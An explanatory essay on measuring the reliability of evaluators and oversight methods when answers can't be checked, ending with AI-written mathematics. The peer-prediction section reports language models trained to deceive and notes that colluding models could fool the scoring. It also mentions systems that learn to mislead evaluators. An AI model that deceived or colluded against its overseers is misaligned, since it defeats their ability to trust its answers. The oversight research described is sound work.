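Disagreement among raters makes results hard to repeat, because a new group may prefer a different AI system. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They ran simulations based on real ratings, such as 123 people's judgements of whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Most researchers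 use one to five, according to Korn and Welty (2026) in *Building better AI benchmarks*.

The best balance between items and raters depends on what the organiser wants to measure. Korn and Welty recommend more items if she only wants to know how often a model matches the majority's verdict, and more raters if she wants to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common measures.

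*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to contradict this. It found that one rating on each of *n* documents gave more stable results than two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents. The reason is easy to see for a simple average. With *N* items and *K* raters per item, the variance of the average is

*V*/*N* + *D*/(*NK*)

where *V* is how much items differ in quality and *D* is how much raters differ about the same item. The budget fixes *NK*, so the second term stays the same and the first gets smaller as the organiser adds items. But with one rating per item, she can't learn whether people agree about any of them.

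The formula assumes that a rater's errors are independent from item to item, but a lenient rater is probably lenient on every item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations on one measure, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxic comments.

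All these numbers measure whether another study would get the same result. The five raters with a shared misconception would give perfectly repeatable results and still be wrong 30% of the time.

### Estimating error rates from disagreements

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any answers. The usual procedure starts by treating the majority verdict on each claim as correct. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and uses these estimates to give better raters more weight. This changes some of the provisional answers, so the procedure repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

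A simplified case shows how disagreements can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the claims are true, and each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims. Define a rater's skill as *s* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is her chance of being right, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If two raters make mistakes independently and agree on a share *a* of claims, then

2*a* − 1 = *s*₁*s*₂

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown skills. Suppose Farah and George agree on 74% of claims, Farah and Hana on 58%, and George and Hana on 56%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Farah's skill is √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so she must be right 90% of the time.

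This fails if the raters' mistakes are correlated. In the second row of the table, Farah and George took the same misleading course and always give the same verdict.

| | Real accuracy (Farah, George, Hana) | Agreement (Farah–George, Farah–Hana, George–Hana) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 90%, 80%, 60% | 74%, 58%, 56% | 90%, 80%, 60% |
| Farah and George share mistakes | 60%, 60%, 90% | 100%, 58%, 58% | 100%, 100%, 58% |

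The calculation treats Farah and George as infallible and gives almost no weight to Hana, who is by far the best of the three. The same could easily happen with a panel of AI judges if two of them are versions of one model.

The method also has to assume that most raters are better than chance. If Farah, George and Hana were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often as in the first row. This assumption is usually safe for ordinary labelling, but it can fail for claims that mislead most people.

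### Consistent and wrong

If only one expert is available, the organiser can have her judge the same claims again after enough time for her to forget her earlier answers. The *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index* uses these repeated ratings to measure expertise. Its name comes from the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, the same Shanteau who compared occupations. The index is

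discrimination / inconsistency

*Discrimination* has a different meaning here. It is how much the expert's ratings vary from one claim to another, whether or not the higher ratings go to the true claims. *Inconsistency* is how much her ratings of the same claim vary. If she rates *n* claims *r* times each, then

discrimination = *r* Σ(*M*ᵢ − *M*)² / (*n* − 1)

inconsistency = ΣΣ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *M*ᵢ)² / (*n*(*r* − 1))

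where *x*ᵢⱼ is a single rating, *M*ᵢ is the average rating of claim *i*, and *M* is the average of all the ratings. Dividing one by the other prevents an expert from scoring well by giving every claim the same rating.

Suppose two toxicologists estimate the probability that each of four claims is true, and do so again a month later.

| Claim | Leo's two ratings | Maya's two ratings |
|---|---|---|
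| A (true) | 60%, 80% | 29%, 31% |
| B (true) | 70%, 90% | 19%, 21% |
| C (false) | 10%, 30% | 79%, 81% |
| D (false) | 20%, 40% | 69%, 71% |
| **Index** | **8.7** | **867** |

Leo gives both true claims higher ratings than both false ones. Maya does the reverse, yet her index is 100 times as high because she repeats her ratings almost exactly. She may be carefully applying an outdated theory.

The index is more useful for ruling people out than for confirming that they judge well. If an expert's repeated ratings of one claim vary about as much as her ratings of different claims, the index will be close to 1, and she probably can't tell the claims apart. A high index shows that she is responding to some difference between the claims, but the organiser still has to find out whether that difference has anything to do with the truth.

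### Judgements that can't all be right

An organiser can also check whether an evaluator's answers are logically consistent. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must sum to 100%, and a flood next year can't be more likely than a flood in the next five years. The organiser can run these checks immediately, even on claims nobody will ever settle.

An evaluator whose probabilities contradict each other must have made a mistake in at least one of them. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that a drug works and a 55% chance that it doesn't. If the drug works, her Brier penalties on the two claims add up to 0.4² + 0.55² = 0.4625. Subtracting 7.5 percentage points from each probability makes them sum to 100% and lowers the total penalty to 0.4513. If the drug doesn't work, the same correction lowers the total from 0.5625 to 0.5513, so the organiser can improve her score without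 knowing anything about the drug.

But the improvement is only about 0.011, and an evaluator can pass the check with answers that are badly wrong or uninformative. Someone who gives a 5% chance that the drug works and a 95% chance that it doesn't is consistent, yet gets a total penalty of 1.8 if it works. Answering 50% to both is also consistent and tells the organiser nothing. More demanding checks can cover many related claims, but an evaluator with a coherent false theory can pass those too.

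Consistency checks are best for detecting carelessness and confusion. In a forecasting experiment, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, excluded 72 people who gave logically impossible answers to at least two questions. An example would be giving a 25% chance of fewer than 1,000 cases and a 50% chance of fewer than 800.

### When a minority knows what the majority will say

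*Peer prediction* uses the relationship between people's answers to reward honesty, without simply rewarding agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, and their slides introduce it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point?

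A question in the 1982 American SAT exam asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4 because travelling around the larger circle adds an extra turn. The people who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can easily guess that most people will say 3, but someone who says 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle may therefore be able to recognise the people who can by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

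In 2004 Drazen Prelec turned this asymmetry into a scoring rule, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. In its simplest form, their score is

ln(*x* / *y*) + Σ *x*ₖ ln(*z*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

In the first part, *x* is the share of people who gave the same answer as this person, and *y* is the average of everyone's predictions for that share. This part rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. The second part compares the person's prediction for each answer *k*, *z*ₖ, with the actual share, *x*ₖ. This part reaches its maximum of zero when the predictions are exactly right.

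Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 3 and predict that 95% of people will say 3 and 5% will say 4. The other 30 answer 4 and predict that 75% will say 3 and 25% will say 4.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88.5% | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 30% | 8.1% | 1.31 | −0.01 | 1.30 |

The averages are geometric means, so they don't add up to 100%. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer, but the minority scores much higher.

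Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, people get their best expected score by answering honestly if everyone else does. The proof depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about how common it is. Suppose it is equally likely that 30% or 70% of people believe a claim. Someone who believes it should expect 58% of people to agree with her, while someone who doesn't should expect 42% to believe it. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than others predict. The proof also requires a large group of people who start with the same expectations (a *common prior*) and differ only in what they have learned since. Real evaluators rarely meet this condition exactly.

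*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and people paid by their scores answered more truthfully. This is good evidence that the method can discourage bluffing. But people know what they recognise, so the tests don't show that the method helps anyone answer a difficult question correctly.

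Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* explains a later version that treats surprisingly popular answers as more likely to be true. This works for the circle puzzle, but the formula uses only people's answers and predictions. Suppose the 30 people had instead read the same false article about a vaccine and knew that most others hadn't. If everyone made the same predictions as before, their false belief would also score 1.30. The method would have succeeded in encouraging honest answers, but an organiser who took the winning answer as true would be misled.

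### Predicting another team's forecast

Researchers have proposed many other scoring rules of this kind, and a review by Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. In *reciprocal scoring*, a simple rule that Karger and colleagues developed with Philip Tetlock, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting another team's median forecast.

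Judges who are scored on whether they agree may all settle on an easy answer. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If each expects the others to say 0, none of them can gain by saying anything else, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

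Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work would lead them all to the same answer. They therefore recommend choosing people with strong records and keeping the teams apart. But if careful forecasters share a bias, they will converge on a biased answer, and anyone who notices the bias will lose money by correcting for it.

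Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information they think the other team lacks, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will probably find such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it would still have to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median forecast.

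In a test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win $100 for matching the real outcomes, and others for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest entered a random draw for the same prizes.

| Group | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
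| Rewarded for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel improved their forecasts about as much as rewarding them for matching the outcomes. The panel-based reward worked slightly less well (p = 0.03) on a secondary measure that included the ranges people gave, but that measure is flawed because it penalises people for honestly giving wide ranges.

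The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a well-informed target tied to the facts. If a question is unanswerable, the organiser can't reward either team for being right.

Karger and colleagues then tried the method on questions of that kind. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of them. Nobody can observe how many would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt. The two sets of answers converged, and the researchers argue that the teams' recommendations hold up well in hindsight. That later evidence is a better reason to trust the recommendations than the convergence is, since the forecasters were trying to match each other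 and would probably have converged anyway.

### Language models that predict each other

Qiu and colleagues use a small language model, which they call the expert, to score the answers of larger ones. The expert estimates how likely one model is to give a particular answer, then reads a different model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is

ln P(target's answer, given this answer) − ln P(target's answer)

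A model scores 0.69 if reading its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. An uninformative answer scores about zero. This removes the simplest way to cheat, because if every model always answered "safe", the expert would already expect that answer and no model would gain from giving it.

Coordinated lying is harder to prevent. If all the models reversed their real answers, saying "safe" whenever they believed "dangerous", each answer would predict the others as well as before. An expert that understood the pattern would give the lies the same scores as honest answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy with the highest expected score if the models and the expert have the same prior beliefs, and that large, diverse groups can make up for some differences in those beliefs. But the theorems cover only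 one model lying on its own, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research.

In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than using an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion. The answers came from four copies of the model, and only one was told to deceive, so most answers were honest.

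The researchers also found that small experts were often better than large ones. They suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between scores and whether answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge (billion parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency check | AI judge |
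|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Even useful scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, so a correlation's sign and how it compares with others matter more than its size. With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. An organiser who picked the wrong expert could therefore train a model to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs an answer key.

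The scores were also less reliable when more of the models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one model was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but the results with three were mixed.

The method seems to work best in subjects where people have other ways to check answers. Across topics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics.

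They also tested a model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as a more realistic example of deception than a model told to lie. Small experts again identified its answers effectively. However, reported bugs in that paper's training make the example less realistic than it seemed.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert can say which answer is right, but each can recognise a wrong one in their own field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like these.

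Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the diagnosis in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the answer. If the specialist says no, the organiser checks whether the AI system chose that diagnosis.

A system that chose correctly will never have chosen the excluded diagnosis. A system that chose wrongly picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the excluded one is equally likely to be any of them, so the two will match with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of its answers that survive, then

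1 − *q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

which rearranges to

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and 90% of answers surviving, *A* is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Out of 1,000 answers, specialists would have ruled out 100. Each of these represents three wrong answers, so an estimated 300 are wrong and 700 are right.

The random choice of specialist is essential. If specialists picked whichever option was easiest to reject, they might exclude absurd diagnoses that the AI system would never choose. None of its answers would then be excluded, and the formula would give 100% accuracy however bad the system was.

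Judgements that only exclude an option contain less information, so the organiser needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* full answers, she needs

(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n*

exclusions. This is about 3.9 times as many in the example, but 71 times as many if there are 16 options and the system is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues encountered this problem with a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries. Exclusions alone gave an average estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, and varied widely between runs. On a larger set of medical abstracts, the two estimates were much closer, at 68.8% and 70.4%. Combining exclusions with a few full answers usually gave steadier results than either alone.

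The researchers generated all these exclusions from known answers, so the experiments did not include specialists' mistakes, which would distort the estimate. In the four-option example, if specialists rejected the correct diagnosis 10% of the time when it was in their field, but never accepted a wrong one, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to about 64%.

If the specialists are reliable, the organiser could find the right diagnosis by asking all four. The method therefore suits claims that a group of experts could check but no single expert can, and it saves her from consulting the whole group about every case. The right answer also has to be among the options. If it never was, every specialist would correctly say no, and the formula would still put the accuracy of an always-wrong system at about 25%.

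## Does skill learned on checkable claims carry over to uncheckable ones?

Training and auditing evaluators both eventually depend on claims whose answers somebody knows. Even Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction method needed an answer key to choose the model that does the scoring. The organiser must then decide how far a good record on those claims justifies trusting the same evaluators on claims without known answers.

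An evaluator who approves whatever sounds plausible can build up a good record without being able to tell true claims from false ones. As long as the plausible claims are true and the implausible ones are false, her verdicts will match those of someone who can tell. Testing both people on more claims of the same kind won't reveal the difference between them.

Suppose two evaluators, Nina and Oscar, practice on 1,000 claims, of which 950 are either plausible and true or implausible and false. Nina always judges claims by how plausible they sound. Oscar can tell true claims from false ones but makes a few careless mistakes.

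| Evaluator | Right where plausibility and truth coincide (950 claims) | Right where they conflict (50 claims) | Practice score | Score on uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 950 | 0 | 95% | 60% |
| Oscar | 902 | 48 | 95% | 95% |

The last column assumes that plausibility and truth coincide on only 60% of the uncheckable claims, and that Oscar's skill carries over completely. The organiser sees only the two people's practice scores, which are the same.

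She could still tell them apart using the 50 claims where plausibility misleads. She can find them by asking untrained people how plausible each claim sounds and comparing their answers with the key. If she then builds a test in which half the claims are misleading, Nina will score 50% and Oscar about 95%.

Most evaluators probably fall somewhere between Nina and Oscar. If an evaluator follows plausibility on a share *g* of claims and gets the rest right, and plausibility and truth coincide on a share *c*, her accuracy is

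1 − *g*(1 − *c*)

An evaluator who follows plausibility half the time scores 97.5% in practice and 80% on the uncheckable claims. Her error rate is eight times as high on the uncheckable claims because misleading claims are eight times as common there. A difference of two or three points between high-scoring evaluators in practice can therefore become a much larger difference on the uncheckable claims.

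The organiser can't measure *c* for the uncheckable claims without knowing which of them are true. *c* could be well below 60% if the claims come from an AI system that has learned to sound plausible.

### What has to stay the same

Evaluators' accuracy on practice claims carries over to new claims only if the cues that indicated truth during practice still do. The organiser can partly test this without knowing which claims are true, by mixing practice claims with real ones, removing the labels, and seeing whether a person or a simple statistical model can tell the two kinds apart. If they can, the practice claims are unrepresentative in some way. Failing to tell them apart is weaker evidence that the practice claims are representative, because the claims can look alike even when a cue has become less reliable. For example, medical answers that cite studies might be right 90% of the time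 in the practice set and 50% of the time in real use, even if citations are equally common in both.

An organiser can also change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the evaluators' verdicts change. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply, which revealed bias without anyone having to know which applicants deserved the jobs. The organiser could give one group of evaluators a claim in polished prose and another group the same claim in clumsy prose. If the verdicts differ, style is affecting them, but verdicts that agree may still all be wrong for some other reason.

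The share of true claims also has to stay the same as it was among the practice claims, or the organiser has to correct for the change. An evaluator who approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones can expect 90% of her approvals to be right when half the claims are true. When only 10% are true, she can expect half of her approvals to be wrong, although she is just as good at telling true claims from false ones. The organiser can correct for this with Bayes' rule: the odds that a claim is true before she judges it have fallen ninefold, from 1:1 to 1:9, so the odds that a claim she approves is true also fall ninefold, from 9:1 to 1:1.

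The organiser rarely knows what share of the new claims are true. She can watch the approval rate, which would fall from 50% to 18% in this example, but it would also fall if the evaluator had become stricter, or if the new claims were true just as often but sounded less convincing.

As claims get harder, evaluators may also take longer, feel less sure and disagree more. These signs are useful warnings, but their absence doesn't show that the judgements are reliable, because evaluators agree quickly and confidently on a claim that misleads all of them.

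The last condition concerns the claim-maker's incentives. An evaluator who has learned to find honest mistakes may do badly against a system that is rewarded whenever she approves its answer. An organiser doesn't need an answer key to find out whether engineers trained the system on evaluators' approval, but she does need one to find out how that training affected the system's errors.

Accuracy is a poor guide to this last condition, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, because a judge who simply defers to a usually truthful system will score well. Their alternative is to measure how much better a system does by arguing for the truth:

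ln(judge's confidence in the true answer when the system argues for it) − ln(judge's confidence in the false answer when the system argues for that)

If the judge assigns 80% probability to a truthful system's answer and 60% to a lying system's answer, the difference in their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns 100% to both, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing from honesty. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on how often today's systems happen to lie, so it is a better basis for predictions about later ones. It still requires known answers, and researchers have to tell a system to argue for the false one. A system that lies on instruction may be less skilful than one that learned to lie because lying was rewarded.

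### Tests that come closer to the real problem

Researchers can test evaluators on claims that the evaluators can't check but someone else can. In *sandwiching*, non-experts receive whatever training or assistance the researchers want to test and judge an AI system's answers, and experts supply the right answers afterwards. The name refers to the system's position between non-experts who know less than it does and experts who know more.

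Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment with a chatbot had this form, and so did Recchia and colleagues' questions on law and medicine. Experiments in which the judge can't read the story are similar but test a narrower difficulty, because the judge can understand any passage she is shown. Someone who doesn't know chemistry may not understand the decisive evidence even when she sees it. Sandwiching with real experts covers both evidence the evaluator hasn't seen and evidence she can't understand. It can't cover claims that the experts would also get wrong, because the researchers would then mark the evaluators against a wrong answer key.

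Holding out whole subjects is a stricter test of transfer than holding out single questions. An organiser might train evaluators on law and medicine, then test them on chemistry. Carro and colleagues' follow-up questions stayed on the same topic as the debates, and even there the result could not distinguish full transfer from no transfer.

The number of subjects limits what such a test can show, however many questions each contains. Suppose training raises accuracy by 8 points in one new subject and 6 in another, but lowers it by 2 in a third. The average gain is 4 points, but with only three subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all similar subjects runs from about −9 to +17. Adding 1,000 questions in one subject would make that subject's result more precise but would hardly narrow the interval. A trial with 20 subjects and few questions in each would be much more informative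 than one with three subjects and many questions in each.

To see whether skill fades gradually, an organiser can train evaluators on easy claims and test them on progressively harder ones, as researchers have done with AI systems. If accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, 84% and 80% over four levels, it should be about 76% at the next, provided nothing changes abruptly. But if debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms them below it, as Irving and Askell conjectured, accuracy may fall sharply at the fifth level without any sign of this in the first four.

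Researchers can also raise the capability of the system being judged in steps. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did this in a small study with 100 school mathematics problems, five AI systems acting as debaters or consultants, and a weaker AI judge. Some of the debaters could use a calculator, but the judge could not. In debate, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as the systems became more persuasive. In consultancy, it showed no clear trend, and the judge rewarded honesty less than it would have by ignoring the consultant. The trend for debate is encouraging, but Sudhir and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to hold for systems beyond human ability, and that methods which do well in such experiments may work only where the truth is available.

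### Recording verdicts before the outcome

If a claim will be settled later, an organiser can record evaluators' probabilities now, lock them, and score them when the outcome is known. Nobody has to invent errors or withhold evidence, so the claims are as hard as real ones. A dated record also stops evaluators from wrongly remembering that they had suspected the answer all along.

Predicting whether published research findings will replicate suits this approach well. An evaluator reads a psychology paper, for example, and gives the probability that a new team repeating the experiment will get the same result. The evaluator can't check the finding directly, and the paper's flaws are ones that real researchers made. If the organiser trains a random half of the evaluators, he or she can use the replication results to see whether training improves their judgement of findings that no one had rechecked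 when they made their predictions.

Replication is an imperfect test of whether a finding is true, though. Suppose 60 of 100 findings are true, and that new experiments confirm 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones. An evaluator who knew exactly which findings were true would predict only 86 outcomes correctly, made up of 48 successful replications and 38 failures. A forecaster who gets 75 right is therefore closer to the best possible score than she would seem to be if that score were 100. Teams can also repeat a half-hour laboratory task far more easily than a trial that followed patients for 20 years, so a good record at forecasting replications may come mostly from cheap and simple studies.

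The same problem arises whenever only some of the recorded claims get settled. Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 claims, 300 are eventually settled, and she was right on 255 of those, or 85%. Without assumptions about the other 700, her accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 25.5% (if she got all 700 wrong) to 95.5% (if she got them all right).

Checking a random sample narrows this range quickly. If the organiser pays for a full investigation of 100 of the 700, chosen at random, and finds 70 verdicts right, the evaluator's accuracy on that group is probably between 61% and 79%. The organiser can't do this for claims that no investigation could settle, so she has to defend her extrapolation by argument.

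### AI-written mathematics

These problems already arise with AI-written proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased AI model, that claim progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. Specialists may need months to check just one of these, so for now almost everyone who reads them is judging claims they can't verify.

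The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Experts did not check all 722 manuscripts with equal care, so these 17 (2.4%) can't be used to estimate how many are wrong. Some of the revisions may also have been minor, and the three withdrawals came from one mistake. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean version, which were the majority.

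Training evaluators only on results that Lean has confirmed would prepare them badly for judging the rest. A false proof can't pass the check, so every result in the practice set would be right, and an evaluator who always said "correct" would score 100%. The unconfirmed results would also have a higher error rate than the whole collection. If 5 of every 100 results are wrong and 42 have passed the check, all 5 are among the other 58, a rate of 8.6%. Trainers would need flawed proofs as well, such as the withdrawn manuscripts or drafts that failed the check.

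The organiser would also have to know how the published results were chosen. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help evaluators judge which kinds of problem the model can solve, and so how surprised they should be by a claimed solution.

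A Lean proof isn't a perfect answer key either. In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the Lean result wouldn't show whether the paper's proof is correct, so it couldn't be used to score evaluators' verdicts on the paper.

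### When bad writing stops being a clue

Mathematicians judge unfamiliar proofs partly by how well they are written, and they have to when they receive more manuscripts than they can read. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. When she asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the results, its answer described at least one of the best-known ones as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.

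None of these accounts mentions a mathematical error. The two mathematicians were talking about readability, and an editor may reasonably reject a paper that nobody can follow. But anyone who concluded from the poor writing that the proof was wrong would be relying on a cue from a different setting. Among proofs that strangers email to professors, incomprehensible writing probably goes with bad mathematics, because people who can prove hard theorems have usually learned to explain them. An AI system may be able to prove a theorem without being able to explain the proof. A mathematician with decades of experience could therefore have an excellent record of rightly discarding unsolicited proofs and still discard correct ones from this collection.

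Clear writing could also fail as a cue in the opposite direction, by leading evaluators who trust it to approve more errors. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will improve the exposition and citations in future releases, so the next set of papers may be much easier to read but no more likely to be correct.

### Who wrote down what they expected?

The manuscripts would be a good test of judgement if people had recorded specific expectations before the checks were finished. Some people made public predictions, but these were too vague to score. Sutherland's forecast covers the whole collection and gives no probability for any particular paper.

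OpenAI's verdicts on an earlier set of proofs show both the value of such records and the trouble with vague ones. In February 2026, the company attempted ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first thought its proof of the second problem was likely correct, then changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI gave at least five of the other proofs "a high chance of being correct", while several remained under review.

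This is more candid than most announcements. But "a high chance" is too vague to score, because a wrong proof incurs a Brier penalty of 0.81 if the phrase means 90% and only 0.36 if it means 60%. "Likely correct" has the same problem. If the company had given a probability for each of the ten proofs, readers could have scored its judgement and compared it with that of outside experts. Ten problems would still be too few to say much about calibration, though 372 would be enough.

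A later case comes closer to providing a record of a checker's prior belief. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists will check the work: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, and Ryan Williams of MIT. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams says he is "on the record" as not believing a stronger version of the hypothesis.

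The stronger version implies the ordinary one, so if OpenAI's disproof is right, Williams was right too. But he could be right about the hypothesis even if the disproof is wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that people are especially bad at noticing faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct. A checker who already finds the conclusion plausible has to guard against this, and colleagues who start with a different view can help. A Lean version, which OpenAI published at the specialists' request, is a better safeguard, provided it proves the same statement as the paper.

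OpenAI has promised to add Lean versions of more results from the October collection, so an organiser could run a proper test at little cost. She would choose 100 unconfirmed results at random, ask trained and untrained evaluators for the probability that each is right, and publish their answers with a date. Later Lean proofs would settle some of the correct results but none of the wrong ones, because a missing proof may just mean that nobody has managed to write it yet. Evaluators scored only on the confirmed results would learn to approve everything, so the organiser would also have to pay mathematicians to look for errors in the rest.

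Evaluators could keep a similar record even for work that outsiders can't see. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about quantum field theory while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, they want to "be convinced that it is correct" before they release it. Each physicist could now write down the probability that the proof is correct.

### Does skill at judging arguments travel further?

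Irving and Askell suspected that the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over between subjects even though expertise often doesn't. This is plausible because some faults look much the same in every subject. A judge doesn't need to know chemistry to notice that a debater has contradicted himself or ignored an objection. If evaluators could practise spotting such faults on checkable questions and then spot them in any subject, an organiser would not need practice items from every subject.

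But a judge also has to understand what the argument is about. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate in which two computer scientists argued before a lay judge about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably the same. Roughly, the question is whether a computer can solve more problems efficiently if it can make random choices. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so he never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

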